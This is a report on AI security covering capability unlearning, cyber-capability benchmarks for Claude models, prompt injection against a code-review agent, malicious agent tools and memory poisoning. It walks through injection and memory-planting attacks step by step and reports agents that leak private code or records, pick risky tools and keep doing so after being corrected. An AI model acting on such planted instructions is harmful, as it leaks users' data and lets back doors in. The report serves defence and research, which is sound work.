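*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a further step to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the deleted medical documents. The table gives the results for a model with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how little probability the model gives to correct answers, so a larger increase means the model has forgotten more. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker needs to make the model predict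 such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Method | Loss added in medicine | Loss added in biology | Loss added in general subjects | Tokens to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with backward steps | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2,090,000 |

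Before any fine-tuning, RMU looks the most thorough, but an attacker needs hardly more text to undo it than to undo filtering alone. Testing the finished model therefore gives little indication of how long the removal will last. Every method also made the model worse at biology, which was not a target for removal. For each point that loss rose in medicine, it rose by about 0.35 points in biology with document filtering and about 0.14 with the version with backward steps.

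Even two million tokens, the figure for predicting medical text, is little for an attacker, at roughly one ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining. On medical questions, the model with backward steps still did worse than the filtered one after a longer attack. The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. Filtering withstood an attack of 85 million tokens in one experiment and 100,000 in the other, so neither number predicts what an attacker would need for a different subject or a much bigger model.

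### Whether the results carry over to code

Glarou and Jaggi limit their argument to capabilities that a model can acquire only from data on the subject. Much of virology fits this description, because nobody can deduce the surface proteins of a particular virus from general knowledge, so a model that never reads about them won't know them. Spotting a missing length check is different, because a model that knows how programs use memory can work out that 17 bytes won't fit into a 16-byte buffer.

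Code is also harder to label. A patch that adds a length check is a good example of safe programming, but it shows where a vulnerability was. Filtering out such patches may make the model write less secure code, while keeping them teaches it what flaws look like. Gradient routing works better than filtering when labels are uncertain, but even perfect labels wouldn't solve this problem, because the same lines teach both skills.

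The few experiments on security have had less encouraging results than those on biology, or have tested something easier. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used training to greatly reduce a model's scores on multiple-choice questions about offensive security, with little effect on its scores on general computing. But a model that picks the wrong definition of an attack might still be able to carry one out when it can see the code and try several times.

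Other attempts did more damage. When *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used an existing collection of cybersecurity text as the material to forget, the model's general abilities dropped sharply. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods made models forget chosen pieces of code, but often made them significantly less useful. It proposes a gentler method, which removes the probability of the unwanted code and preserves the relative probabilities of the alternatives. That may suit a developer who wants to remove copyrighted code, but an attack skill isn't a fixed piece of text.

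Gradient routing may be more useful in later training, where agents practise long tasks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) attaches two small add-ons to a model, one to keep and one to throw away. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour in a practice attempt, only the disposable add-on learns from that attempt, at double strength. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters. A developer could perhaps treat exploit writing as the unwanted behaviour, but this would confine only what the model learned from those attempts, and any skill from pretraining would remain.

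### Anthropic's three attempts

Anthropic has tried two of these approaches, or something like them, on commercial models. In April 2026, it announced that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method, but it reports clear gains in software engineering over the previous model, Opus 4.6.

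Opus 4.7's result on CyberGym looks like a modest success, because its coding had improved over Opus 4.6's but its score on this security benchmark had not. In each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, the model gets a rough description of a known flaw in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, while thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives a score of 74% for Opus 4.6.

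The ten-point gap with Mythos Preview is weak evidence, because Mythos Preview was a larger and generally more capable model. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is fairer, but chance could easily produce a one-point gap. The comparison that matters is between Opus 4.7 with and without the special effort, and it isn't clear what the model would have scored without it.

In another test, however, Opus 4.7 did better at developing exploits than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives models crashes from an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asks them to turn the crashes into exploits. Thezvi reports that Opus 4.6 got at least partway in about 23% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in about 45%. Anthropic later gave a figure of 35% for Opus 4.7, still well above Opus 4.6's. Complete exploits remained rare, with two in 250 attempts (0.8%) for Opus 4.6 and three in 250 (1.2%)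 for Opus 4.7.

According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic intentionally avoided training its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Both models still improved at these tasks. Opus 4.8 reached 78.8% on CyberGym and wrote complete Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts. General progress may have caused all of this improvement, or Anthropic may have stopped doing whatever it did to hold Opus 4.7 back.

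Opus 5 came out in July, less than two months after Opus 4.8. The table compares both with Mythos 5, using figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. All the tests ran without safeguards. The last column shows how much of the distance between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the new model covered:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Task | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
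|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | Find a flaw without hints and trigger it | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top score | Use the flaw to take over the program's flow | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets | 31% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 exploits | 99 exploits | 132 exploits | 75% |
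| CyScenarioBench | Carry out an attack in several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 almost caught up at finding flaws but remained behind at exploiting them. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 beats all other models on one demanding coding benchmark, so weaker coding skill alone doesn't explain its weakness at exploits.

Opus 5 is cheaper than Mythos 5 and probably smaller, so the gap between them could come from size as much as from the missing security training. A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of Opus 5, one with security training and one without. The near-tie at finding flaws may also make Opus 5 look better than it is. OSS-Fuzz counts any crash that shows a memory error, and every target was known to have one. If the remaining fifth of the targets were too hard for both models, the test couldn't show which was better at finding subtle flaws.

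AISI also got a different result when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks, finding the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight out of ten attempts. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can make substantial progress without writing a new browser exploit. They also have no defenders responding to attacks. A model that is relatively weak at exploits could still be dangerous to a small company with poor security.

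Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Most of this drop probably comes from a change of rule rather than from leaving out the security training. Anthropic began to let Opus 5's users look for vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers need more often. It also made the classifiers less likely to block ordinary defensive work. Opus 5's classifiers still caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's did. Anthropic later allowed source code searches on Fable 5.1 too, so the rule doesn't seem to depend on a model being poor at exploits.

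The classifiers also lowered attack performance far more than any of these training choices did. With its default safeguards on, Opus 4.8 scored 1.0% on CyberGym, down from 78.8%, and made no progress on any of the Firefox exploits.

### Which skills come apart

The evidence suggests that training can't remove a model's ability to find vulnerabilities while keeping its ability to review code. Opus 5 had no deliberate security training, yet it found flaws at almost the rate of Mythos 5, apparently because it had become a better programmer. The best evidence that the two skills can be separated is Opus 4.7's flat CyberGym score, but that evidence is too small and too poorly explained to outweigh the Opus 5 result. A developer might be able to remove narrower skills that reviewers seldom use, such as searching compiled programs. Anthropic handles that case with a classifier.

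Removing all security skill looks harder still. Nobody has shown that a model can lose the ability to find and exploit flaws in real programs and still program well. The multiple-choice results show only that a model can lose some knowledge about security. Even if removal succeeded, programmers who rely on a model with no knowledge of attackers' methods would probably end up with more vulnerabilities in their own code.

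There is a better case for training a model to find flaws but not exploit them. Exploits often require specialised knowledge, such as how to get past a particular browser's defences, which is closer to the biology knowledge that filtering can remove. Opus 5 shows that a commercial model can be excellent at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. But the gap is shrinking. The share of attempts that produced a complete Firefox exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4% in one release, without any deliberate security training. Thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 5* that keeping models at this size and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long", though it can buy some time. That seems right, and a few months would help defenders who are already fixing flaws.

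The length of the delay depends partly on how the model is deployed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through outside tools, such as online retrieval. If a developer filtered every guide to browser exploits out of the training data, an agent with a search tool could still look one up, and an agent that programs well might need little more than that.

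## How tools change the risk

A search tool can give a model knowledge that its training left out, but it also lets strangers add text to the model's input. Other tools let the model act on that text. Both effects appear when the code-review assistant moves from stage one, where a programmer pastes in code and reads the reply, to stage two, where the assistant reads proposed changes, runs the tests and posts comments itself.

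### From a wrong answer to an unwanted action

At stage one, a mistake by the model is only text on the programmer's screen. If the assistant suggests deleting a file, the file stays until somebody deletes it. At stage two, the wrapper carries out the model's requests within whatever limits the company has set, often before anyone has read them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

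Tools also change who can supply the model's input. At stage one, the programmer chooses what to paste. At stage two, anyone who can propose a change can get text into the prompt through its code, comments or description. They can also do so through test output, because their code runs during the tests and can print anything, and the wrapper adds what it prints to the prompt. A person who reads only the proposed change might never see that text.

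Running the tests also runs a stranger's program, which is dangerous even if the model ignores every instruction in it. Software projects faced this problem long before language models, and a common answer is to run the tests on an isolated machine that holds no secrets. Isolation still helps, but it doesn't stop the tests' output from reaching the model.

Security researchers have found both kinds of problem in real products. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Microsoft's service for managing software projects could steer a coding agent into opening sensitive data with the developer's own permissions. In October, Forever Security reported finding a planted file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for files with this name for guidance on a project, and this one contained an instruction to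 install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't find out how the file got there (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

### A prompt injection, step by step

Suppose the company keeps one project public and the rest private. The assistant can read all of them so that it can check how they fit together. An outside contributor wants to see some of the private code.

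1. The contributor opens a pull request on the public project. It fixes a real typo, but a code comment in the same file contains an instruction for AI reviewers. The instruction, worded like a project rule, is to compare the change with a certain private file and quote the relevant lines.
2. A programmer asks the assistant to review the change. The wrapper runs the reading tool and adds the file to the prompt, including the comment.
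3. The model treats the comment as part of its task and outputs a request to read the private file.
4. The wrapper recognises a valid request for a file that the assistant may read, and adds the contents to the prompt.
5. The model outputs a request to post a review that quotes the private code.
6. The wrapper posts the review on the public pull request, where the contributor reads it.

The wrapper works as designed throughout, and the company meant to allow every one of these tool calls, but a stranger chose them. The programmer did nothing wrong and may not notice anything until the review appears. Some attacks don't even need the user to act. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) mentions one such case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data.

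A well-trained model would often ignore the comment at step 3. If it doesn't, the company can still prevent the theft by denying the model access to the private file at step 4 or by holding back the review at step 6.

### Why the risk lies in combinations

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out at the same time. The theft above depends on all three. An assistant that could read only public code would have no private code to leak. One that reviewed only employees' changes would never read the contributor's comment, and one that sent its reviews only to the programmer would keep the private code inside the company.

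His real example is a set of tools that GitHub published for agents. The tools could read both public issues, which anyone can file, and private repositories, and they could create pull requests that others can see. Users often assemble the same combination without noticing, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers. Each supplier can't see what else the user has installed. Chu (2026) makes the general point in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that harm to agents comes from combining authorised actions, rather than from any single action.

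Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's version because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. This matters when the assistant reviews code, because a contributor who wants the company to accept a back door can succeed by influencing what the assistant does to the repository, without stealing anything.

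Meta's example coding agent has B and C, so it gives up A by filtering what it reads by author. The code-review assistant couldn't do this without ignoring outside contributors, whose changes probably need the most careful review. It could instead give up B and see only public code, or give up C and have a person approve each comment. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For instance, it might start with internet access and no private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

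Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and a study published by Anthropic suggests that most do. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request partway through each session, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code refused it. People who click "OK" every few steps evidently stop reading, so a company that relies on approval should ask for it rarely.

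The number of routes for stealing data also grows faster than the number of tools. Everything a tool returns goes into the same prompt, so the model can pass the output of any reading tool to any sending tool. With 5 tools that read private data and 4 that can send data out, there are 5 × 4 = 20 routes. A fifth sending tool adds 5 more, one for each reading tool, but a security team that approves tools one at a time would see only one new tool. Not all of these routes will be useful to an attacker, so someone has to check which ones are.

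Blocking one path can also leave another open. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor showed how a web page could get Antigravity, Google's coding product, to leak a user's passwords. Antigravity's file-reading tools could not open the file that held them, so the model printed it with a shell command. The browser tool could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.

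Willison thinks tools that send data out are the easiest part to restrict without making an agent much less useful. Companies have usually fixed reported leaks this way. But tools meant for other purposes can also send data. For example, loading an image from an attacker's server can leak stolen data, because the image's web address can contain it.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Even a small chance of success per attack adds up when an agent reads a lot. If each hostile document has a chance *p* of steering the agent, and the agent reads *n* of them, then

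chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers it to about 18%.

The 200 documents here are all hostile. If only one document in a hundred were hostile, an agent would have to read about 20,000 to meet 200 hostile ones, and the chance of a successful attack over 200 documents from that mix would be only about 2%. How often an agent meets hostile documents depends on the deployment. An assistant that reviews changes from twelve colleagues may never see a hostile document, but on a popular public project, an attacker can open as many pull requests as the moderators allow.

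The formula also holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, and real attempts often aren't. If an agent resists one version of a trick, it will probably resist a close copy, so sending the same comment 200 times achieves much less than the formula predicts. But an attacker who can watch the results may learn from each failure and do better. Attempts against different customers aren't independent either. A comment that works against one company's assistant will probably work against others built on the same model, so many of them could fail on the same day.

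### How well models resist injection

If training could reduce *p* to almost nothing, companies could combine tools much more freely. Public contests show that models have improved, but that persistent attackers can still succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a contest in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and most agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

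A later contest is closer to the code-review assistant's situation, because it tested only instructions hidden in material that agents read, and some of the agents were coding agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. The success rate was about 3% overall and ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed sometimes, but the seventeenfold difference between the best and the worst suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the risk.

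Developers' own tests of newer models also show progress. The table gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's results as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and Cross.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
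| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions hidden in outside material | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Instructions given to the model directly | 0.01% |

These tests differ too much to rank the companies, but some comparisons within a company are useful. GPT-6 Sol failed far more often when the attack came through outside material, which is how an attack would reach the code-review assistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the previous generation.

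In the results for Opus 4.6, repeated attack attempts were far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten attempts. The measured rate was still below 79% after 200, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

On the coding test, attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. If each hostile comment independently had these chances of success, an attacker who placed 200 comments would have a 98.5% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.8 and a 56% chance against Fable 5. That is a real improvement, but hardly enough for an assistant with access to valuable secrets.

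Anthropic's strongest result comes from Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested three recent models in this mode on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. In the study where human testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode would have blocked 89%.

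Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions include downloading a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals data, but many honest packages have a similar step, and he can't see how any version of auto mode would detect the difference.

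Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 200 hostile documents would have a better than even chance of at least one success. The true rate could be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in finding problems, but customers do give agents long tasks like these.

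Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have performed better in their developers' tests than against determined attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

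### The case that injection has no complete fix

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that better training won't be enough to prevent prompt injection. The article compares the problem with SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

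A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, because the user's request and a stranger's code comment reach it as one stream of tokens. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but David C argues that these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

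He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises limiting what a confused model can do, using conventional software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If the remaining risk is still too high, he says, the job may not suit a language model.

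The argument is persuasive that developers can't guarantee every attack will fail without a built-in boundary. But they can still make successful attacks very rare, and the figures for coding suggest that they are doing so. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage one successful attack would do. A 0.4% chance of success per hostile comment might be acceptable for an assistant that reads public code and posts suggestions, but accepting it would be reckless for one that can read every customer's data. Willison makes a similar point about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security, because attackers keep looking until they find one of the other 5%.

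### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The simplest such design follows a rule that David C quotes from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. While reviewing an outside contributor's change, the assistant could do only what the contributor could already do, such as read public code and post comments. The theft in the earlier example would fail because the assistant couldn't open the private file, but the assistant also couldn't check the change against private code that depends on it.

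*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that gives up less. It uses two models and an interpreter, a small, ordinary program that runs the steps the models produce.

1. The first model sees only the user's request, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls needed to carry it out.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from an untrusted document, such as an email address, a second model reads the document and extracts it. This model has no tools.
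3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy, and blocks the call or asks the user if they conflict.

For a code review, the first model might write a program that fetches the change, has the second model look for flaws, and posts the result. The hostile comment reaches only the second model, which can't request a file, and the program contains no step that opens the private file. If the task did require reading private code, the labels would keep that code out of a public comment.

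CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. As long as the interpreter and the policies are correct, untrusted text can't add a step to the program or send data to anyone the policies exclude. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Many companies would accept that reduction for an agent that handles money.

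The drawbacks would probably be greater for programming. A programmer looking for a bug reads an error message and decides which file to open next, so untrusted text has to influence the choice of actions. A plan written in advance can't easily allow for that. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if the policies require approval too often, users will approve requests without reading them, as the testers of Claude Code did.

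CaMeL protects the agent's actions, but a hostile comment could still cause the second model to describe a dangerous change as safe. That is a serious gap for a code reviewer, whose main output is its assessment of the code. If a person makes the final decision, the damage may be limited to a bad review. But where administrators let the reviewer's approval count towards accepting a change, as GitHub has allowed since September, a misleading review can help a back door get into the code.

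*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one way to narrow the gap, in which a separate model reads each document and can return only an answer in a fixed form. For the code-review assistant, the answer could be a line number and a type of flaw from a list. A hostile file could corrupt the answer about itself, but not the review of other files. However, the assistant would be worse at finding flaws that depend on how several files interact.

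Some commercial products now use rules of this kind. OpenAI released Lockdown Mode to personal accounts in June. The mode limits network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT, but OpenAI says that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer. OpenAI recommends the mode only for people at higher risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

Fixed rules can have loopholes too. Claude's web-reading tool could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already read. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links one at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had read. That closed this route however an attacker might reword the page, whereas training a model to distrust one kind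 of page would probably leave it vulnerable to others.

### Tools that are themselves malicious

Neither a resistant model nor CaMeL gives much protection if the attacker wrote the tool. The model never receives the tool's code, and CaMeL controls what data a tool receives but not what its code does when it runs. *MalTool*, by Hu and colleagues, studies this attack. The attacker uploads a useful-looking tool to a site where users find tools. Once a user installs it and an agent selects it, the tool runs with the agent's privileges. One such site collected more than 934,000 tools within months of its launch, so careful human review of each one is unlikely.

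Hu and colleagues list 13 things such a tool could do, including sending files to the attacker, planting false records in the agent's memory, encrypting files, and slowing the agent down. To see how easily an attacker could produce these tools, they had language models write them. An automatic checker ran each tool to see whether it did the intended harm, and also checked that its code differed enough from earlier versions. If a tool failed, the model tried again with feedback. Despite their safety training, the models produced working tools for between 1.3 cents each (GPT-4o) and 3.3 cents each (Claude Opus 4.6). At those prices, the 1,300 tools in one of the researchers' collections would cost between about $17 and $43.

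They also hid malicious functions inside 5,727 real tools. Users would find these harder to spot because the tools still work as advertised. Existing scanners, including general malware detectors and products made for agent tools, missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. The study shows that such tools are cheap to make and hard to detect, but it doesn't measure how often people install them or agents choose them.

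Careful users can use only a version of a tool that someone has reviewed. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed that this precaution could fail in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin by its unique identifier but never checked that the files they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run code on the user's machine without the user clicking anything. This is an ordinary software bug, unlike prompt injection, and the agents' makers can fix it by adding the missing check.

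## How memory changes the risk

At stage two, a prompt injection lasts only as long as the session. The next review starts with a new prompt, so the attacker has to get hostile text in front of the assistant again. At stage three, the assistant keeps notes between sessions, so a single pull request that gets a false note stored can affect many later reviews.

### How memory works

Memory adds a step at each end of the agent loop. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the wrapper retrieves stored text before the model plans each action, and afterwards stores a record of what happened.

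Products differ in who decides what to store in memory and how much of it is later retrieved. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies another, the project files that coding agents use.

| Design | Who decides what to store | What returns to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | The model, usually when the user says "remember" | The whole list |
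| Extracted facts | A second model, which picks facts out of each exchange and merges them with older ones | The 10 most relevant facts |
| Searchable archive | Nobody; the wrapper stores the whole conversation in short chunks | The 8 most relevant chunks |
| Long history | Nobody; the wrapper keeps everything until the prompt is full | Everything that still fits |
| Project files, such as CLAUDE.md | The user, or the agent when the user allows it | The whole file, at the start of each session |

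To find relevant entries, the wrapper usually converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then fetches the entries whose lists are closest to the current message's list. An attacker who can guess what users will ask about can write an entry that the wrapper is likely to fetch.

Models may also trust stored text more than they should. Das and colleagues point out that memories often enter the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which models learn to trust. A hostile email first reaches the model as tool output, which some defences treat as untrusted. Once the agent has stored the email's text, that text can appear in the system prompt alongside the developer's instructions.

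More convenient designs tend to be easier to attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and finds Hermes much more vulnerable. Hermes automatically loads its stored memory into every new session, which helps with long tasks but also reloads anything an attacker has planted there.

### An attack in one session and its effect in another

Suppose an outside contributor wants to get a back door past the code-review assistant.

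1. In March, the contributor submits a pull request that fixes a real bug. A comment in it, worded as a project convention, says that a program generates the files in the login folder and that they need no security review.
2. The assistant reviews the bug fix correctly and saves the convention for later.
3. In May, the contributor uses another account to submit a change to the login folder that contains a back door. The wrapper retrieves the note, and the assistant skips its security checks.

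Someone checking the March session would see a good review and a plausible note. In the May session, they would find no injected instructions in the change, only a note from the assistant's own memory. To discover the attack, they would have to trace that note back to the contributor. GitHub's rule that an agent should check the lines a note cites might not help, because the comment would be in the project if the company had accepted the March change.

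Gadgil and colleagues compare this to an older problem in web security. Some attacks affect only the person who opens a specially made link, but in a more persistent kind, the website stores the hostile text and serves it to later visitors.

Suppose the wrapper retrieves the contributor's note in 5% of later sessions, and the model follows it each time. Over 300 sessions, the model follows the note about 300 × 0.05 = 15 times, although the assistant encountered the attacker's text only once. An auditor who reads 20 of those sessions at random has roughly a one in three chance of missing all 15.

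Tests confined to one session can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents remained vulnerable to attacks of this kind even when they resisted most attacks within a single interaction. Saved procedures that agents reuse, often called skills, were the most vulnerable kind of stored material.

One response is to give the monitor a memory too. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that keeps a running record of anything relevant to security and consults it before each action. This reduced the success rate of one attack, made up of individually harmless tool calls, from 100% to 8.3%. But the paper leaves poisoned memory out of its threat model, so it doesn't show that the method would catch the contributor.

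### False records that steer later actions

Das and colleagues tested an attack that plants records in the memory of a simulated email assistant. The attacker could only send the user an email, but knew the assistant's standing instructions, memory design and tools. The email contained hidden instructions to wait until the user discussed a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then forward the user's message to the attacker. These instructions entered the assistant's memory when it read the email.

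An automated search refined each email by trying up to 320 versions against a copy of the assistant, and the researchers then tested the best version on new conversations. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant sent the attacker all the personal information in the user's message.

After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design. Without memory, the rates were 5% and 0% respectively, so memory accounts for nearly all of the danger in these tests. Emails written to attack GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in up to 70% of tests. The explicit list was the safest design for GPT-5-mini, with a 15% attack success rate, but the rate for the same design on Gemini was 85%.

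A planted record can also change which tools an agent chooses. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of tools that did the same job, one safe and one risky. An attacker with no special access used ordinary conversation to make the agent store a preference for the risky one. The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a normal task. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools from two popular software frameworks.

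With the planted preference in memory, agents chose the risky tool in at least 97% of tests, even though its description marked it as harmful. They never chose it when their memory was empty or held only harmless entries. When the preference was stored among 100 harmless entries, it still worked at least 91% of the time. Stored text meant to change the order of steps, such as putting a payment before the check that should precede it, worked in 53% to 69% of tests.

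The figures for tool choice are less surprising than they look, because following stored preferences is what memory is for, and the agent couldn't easily tell this preference from a real one. Telling the agent to stop didn't work, which is more worrying. After each correction, later tasks brought the entry back and the agent returned to the risky tool.

### Private records that leak

Many products keep each user's memory separate, which stops one user from asking for another's records. Gao and colleagues show that a malicious tool can get around this, because the agent retrieves the records on behalf of their owner and then passes them to the tool as inputs.

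In one attack, the tool's first reply instructs the agent to include what it retrieves in further calls to the tool. Later replies only mention different subjects, so the wrapper fetches different records each time. The wrapper's limit on tool calls ends this process, but before then the tool can plant a note that restarts the process in a later conversation.

The researchers gave the agent 200 records of medical conversations. With GPT-5-mini, a tool that users called 200 times extracted 80% of the records. After a single call, it extracted 76.5% if the user then asked 200 routine questions in new sessions, on a subject chosen to make the agent retrieve the note planted in its memory. When the questions had little to do with that subject, it extracted 42%.

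Gao and colleagues also ran the attack on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, using their own test data, and extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. In the local set-up with frequent calls, an instruction never to send private data cut extraction from 80% to 32.5%, and a filter on the tool's replies cut it to 54%. The researchers recommend instead that the platform restrict which records each tool may receive, using rules that don't depend on the model. A weather service would then never get medical notes. However, someone has to classify the records, and a tool that legitimately needs private records could still leak them.

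### Records that cross between users and projects

If users share one memory, the attacker may be an ordinary user. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called MINJA. One target was an agent that looked up medical records and used past questions and answers as examples. The attacker asked questions that led the agent to reason that patient A's data was now under patient B. The agent stored this reasoning, and when another user later asked about patient A, it followed the stored example and looked up patient B.

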